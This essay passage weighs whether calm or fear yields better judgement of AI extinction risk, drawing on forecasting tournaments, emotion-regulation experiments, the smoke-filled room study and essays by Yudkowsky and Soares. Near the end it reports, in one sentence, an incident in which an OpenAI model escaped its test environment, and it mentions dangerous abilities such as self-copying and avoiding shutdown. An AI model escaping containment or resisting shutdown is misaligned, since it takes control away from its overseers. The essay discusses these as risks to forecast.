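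Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain their disagreement. The two groups started from different views, and a person could hold either one in any mood. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as when humans reached most continents and large mammals disappeared.

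Many sceptics were also worried by how high their own forecasts were, and one said that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance. The institute noticed that sceptics met deadlines more often and thought they might be more conscientious, but it did not test anyone's personality or record how they felt.

### The June 2026 update

By spring 2026, the superforecasters had moved closer to the experts on how much AI would change the world. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed both groups and the public, asking them to rate AI's likely effect by 2040 on a ten-point scale where credit cards rank 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25.

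The superforecasters changed their forecasts almost twice as much as the experts did. That might show a willingness to learn from surprises, or only that their earlier forecasts were further off. On some questions they now expect faster progress than the experts do. For example, the median superforecaster thought that by 2028 AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, while the median expert said 2030.

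The experts and superforecasters also made forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined in the survey as affordable AI that beats nine out of ten professionals at nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical job. The median forecast in each group was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happened, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

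In a follow-up survey to the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, but raised it to 1% when told to assume AGI by 2070. Specialists went from 2% to 6%. So earlier timelines give a superforecaster a reason to worry more, even if her temperament hasn't changed. But they close only part of the relative gap, since the specialists' estimate was still six times as high under the same assumption.

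### Studies that measure feeling and performance

No study seems to have tested whether calm people judge AI risk better. To do that, researchers would have to record how forecasters feel and then check their forecasts. The nearest research is on politics and the stock market.

*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) compared how the 500 most accurate and 500 least accurate forecasters on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website, explained their predictions. The most accurate forecasters used less emotional language, expressed more uncertainty, cited more sources and wrote more about the past.

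This is better evidence for a restrained style of reasoning than for restrained feelings. The software added up scores for positive and negative words, so a frightened writer could get the same score as a calm one describing something terrible. Skilled forecasters may also have learned that emotional language looks amateurish.

Detachment did not help investors in a study that measured their feelings. Over 20 working days, 101 stock investors rated their feelings each day while making decisions in a simulation. Those with more intense feelings performed better. So did those who were better at telling their feelings apart, apparently because they could keep the feelings from biasing their decisions. For example, an investor who knows that her irritation comes from her train journey rather than the market can discount it.

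In *Do Emotions Benefit Investment Decisions?*, Hinvest, Alsharman and colleagues (2021) had 30 people divide imaginary money between a share and a bank, and measured tiny changes in sweating just before each decision. These reactions were associated with better or worse trading, depending on how the share price moved. Investors also get a result within days, unlike people judging the risk of extinction.

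### Experiments on controlling emotion

Psychologists have also taught people to control their emotions and then measured how much risk they took. In a 2010 laboratory study, Renata Heilman and her colleagues made participants feel fear or disgust. Some participants used reappraisal (thinking about a situation differently so that it provokes less emotion), and others used suppression (hiding the emotion).

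Participants then played two games. In one, they pumped up a virtual balloon, earning more with each pump but losing the money if it burst. People who had reappraised their fear or disgust took more risks. In the other, they drew cards from decks, some of which paid well at first but lost money in the long run. People who had reappraised their emotions made better choices early in the game, before players could say which decks were good.

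The balloon game mainly measures willingness to take risks. The card game comes closer to measuring good judgement, because some decks are better than others, but players don't estimate probabilities in either game. A later study of the card game found that reappraisal helped women and made men's decisions worse, so even that benefit may not be general. *Emotion Regulation and Behavior in an Individual Decision Trading Experiment* measured whether people chose the option with the best average return, which is a stricter standard. Reappraisal changed how bodily arousal affected those choices, especially after a loss, while suppression had no similar effect.

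According to *Towards an Integrative Framework of Self-Regulation* (Colombi, Fusi and colleagues, 2026), people who habitually reappraise are also less sensitive to possible losses. This helps a player who is too timid in a balloon-inflating task, but it could be harmful in an official who is deciding whether to release a dangerous AI system and already cares too little about what might go wrong.

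Another problem with applying these experiments to AI is that fear of AI is usually integral, whereas Heilman's participants had incidental emotions and so lost no information about the balloon by calming down. A researcher who calms herself by thinking "the tests would have caught it" also changes her opinion of the danger, and the thought will calm her just as well if it is false.

### The smoke-filled room

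Calm people can also mislead each other. In an experiment the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, students filled in a questionnaire while smoke came into the room through a vent. Of the 24 students who were alone, 18 (75%) reported the smoke within six minutes. Of the ten who sat with two actors who ignored it, only one did.

In another eight groups, all three people were ordinary students. If each had been as likely to report the smoke as a student on their own (75%), someone would have reported it in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone did in three of the eight (38%). Each student tried to look unworried while checking how the others were reacting, and saw two people who looked unworried. Some of those who stayed decided the smoke was steam or vapour from the air conditioning.

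In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm does more than alert people to a fire, since they may already have smelled smoke. It also lets everyone know at once that it is acceptable to leave. He thought no such signal would ever come for AI, and that most experts would keep saying AGI was far away until it was very close.

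The public reaction since then only partly bears him out. People have been readier to express alarm than the essay suggested. ChatGPT came close to being an alarm, as most of the rise in American concern came between 2022 and 2023, and prominent scientists soon signed warnings about extinction. Coxon's resignation in September 2026 led to calls for hearings within days. But no event has made it obvious to everyone that it is time to act, and experts who watched the same systems improve still disagree about whether they have seen signs of danger.

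The experiment doesn't show that AI is dangerous, either. The smoke was staged and harmless, so the students who stayed were right to think they were safe, though they had done little to find out. If two actors had run out screaming at harmless steam, they might have misled people just as badly by convincing them they were in danger.

AI researchers seem to watch each other. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds by 2030. The institute thinks the most likely reason is that a trusted colleague's change of mind would signal surprising news, and that pressure to conform matters less. Either way, silence can be misleading. Suppose ten engineers are uneasy about a new model, but each stays quiet because the other nine look calm. Each thinks she is the only one who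 is uneasy. An anonymous vote before the meeting would take little effort and would show that all ten are.

### Avoidance, respectability and Soares's advice

Some detachment is avoidance. A person who feels nothing about AI because she has stopped reading about it shows what Suleyman calls pessimism aversion, and her calm isn't evidence about the danger. She could check whether she is avoiding the subject by asking what she would do differently if the risk were twice as high. If she has no answer, she may not have thought about the risk enough for her calm to reflect a judgment about it.

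Detachment can also be a tone that people adopt to seem respectable. Nate Soares argued against this in a 2025 essay, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He said that listeners are good at picking up social cues, so they treat a belief in extinction risk as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to take the risk seriously if the speaker treats it as an obvious and serious problem. He urged people, including those who work in policy, to say what they believe. His evidence was largely his own experience of speaking this way and the advance praise from prominent readers for his book with Yudkowsky.

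That evidence is weak because people who found the book absurd were unlikely to endorse it. The advice also works equally well for false beliefs. Someone who is wrong about AI will be more persuasive if he sounds unashamed, and his listeners will be worse off. Some people also hesitate because they are unsure rather than embarrassed. A specialist who puts the chance of extinction at 3% would mislead her audience if she spoke as though she expected it.

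Soares's argument about honesty is stronger. Listeners use tone to guess how strongly someone believes what he says. If a scientist believes there is a 25% chance of catastrophe but mentions "certain longer-term considerations", her audience will reasonably assume she means a much smaller risk. She can avoid misleading them, without imitating anyone's confidence, by saying "I think there is a one in four chance that this kills most people, and I could easily be wrong". That sentence is alarming, but it also includes a number and an admission of uncertainty, both of which Zong and colleagues found more often in accurate forecasts.

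### Which methods have evidence behind them?

Separating probability from badness should stop dread from being counted twice, as it was in the water company's table. In the 2022 tournament, participants gave probabilities and also said how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, between different risks. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share, even though their estimates of extinction were far apart. A single question about how worried they were would have hidden either the agreement or the disagreement. But the tournament had no comparison group that answered a combined question, so it can't show that separating the questions makes either answer more accurate.

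People's estimates also depend on the form of the question. When the institute surveyed the public about extinction, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An institute employee expected specialists to be less affected, but nobody had checked. Anyone who puts AI risk below 1% could express the estimate in both forms and see whether they still believe it.

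Writing forecasts down in advance has better support, at least as a way to expose mistakes. Without the record from 2022, the superforecasters could have convinced themselves that they had always expected an AI system to win a gold medal in mathematics. People can also record what would change their minds. A worried participant in the adversarial collaboration might start at 25%, give some reassuring finding a 20% chance, and decide to drop to 6.2% if it appears and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't. Weighted by their chances, these figures average 25%, matching her starting forecast (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7%). Having recorded them, she would find it harder to claim later that the result was irrelevant.

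Structured work with opponents has a poor record of producing agreement. After dozens of hours of work per person, the best question the two groups had found was whether evaluators would discover by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. They did learn what evidence each side would accept, and the sceptics said that real demonstrations would shift their views where theory had not. The Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, is close to what they had in mind, though it would still have to meet the question's exact terms.

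Taking the median of everyone's forecasts is the simplest method and has the strongest evidence. In the 2022 tournament, it improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over a typical individual, far more than the difference between superforecasters and experts. It doesn't require anyone to calm down, because one person's fear can offset another's excitement. It works best when people write down their estimates before they hear each other's, so they don't all adopt the same mood. But a median can't correct an error that nearly everyone shares, and in 2022 nearly everyone expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.
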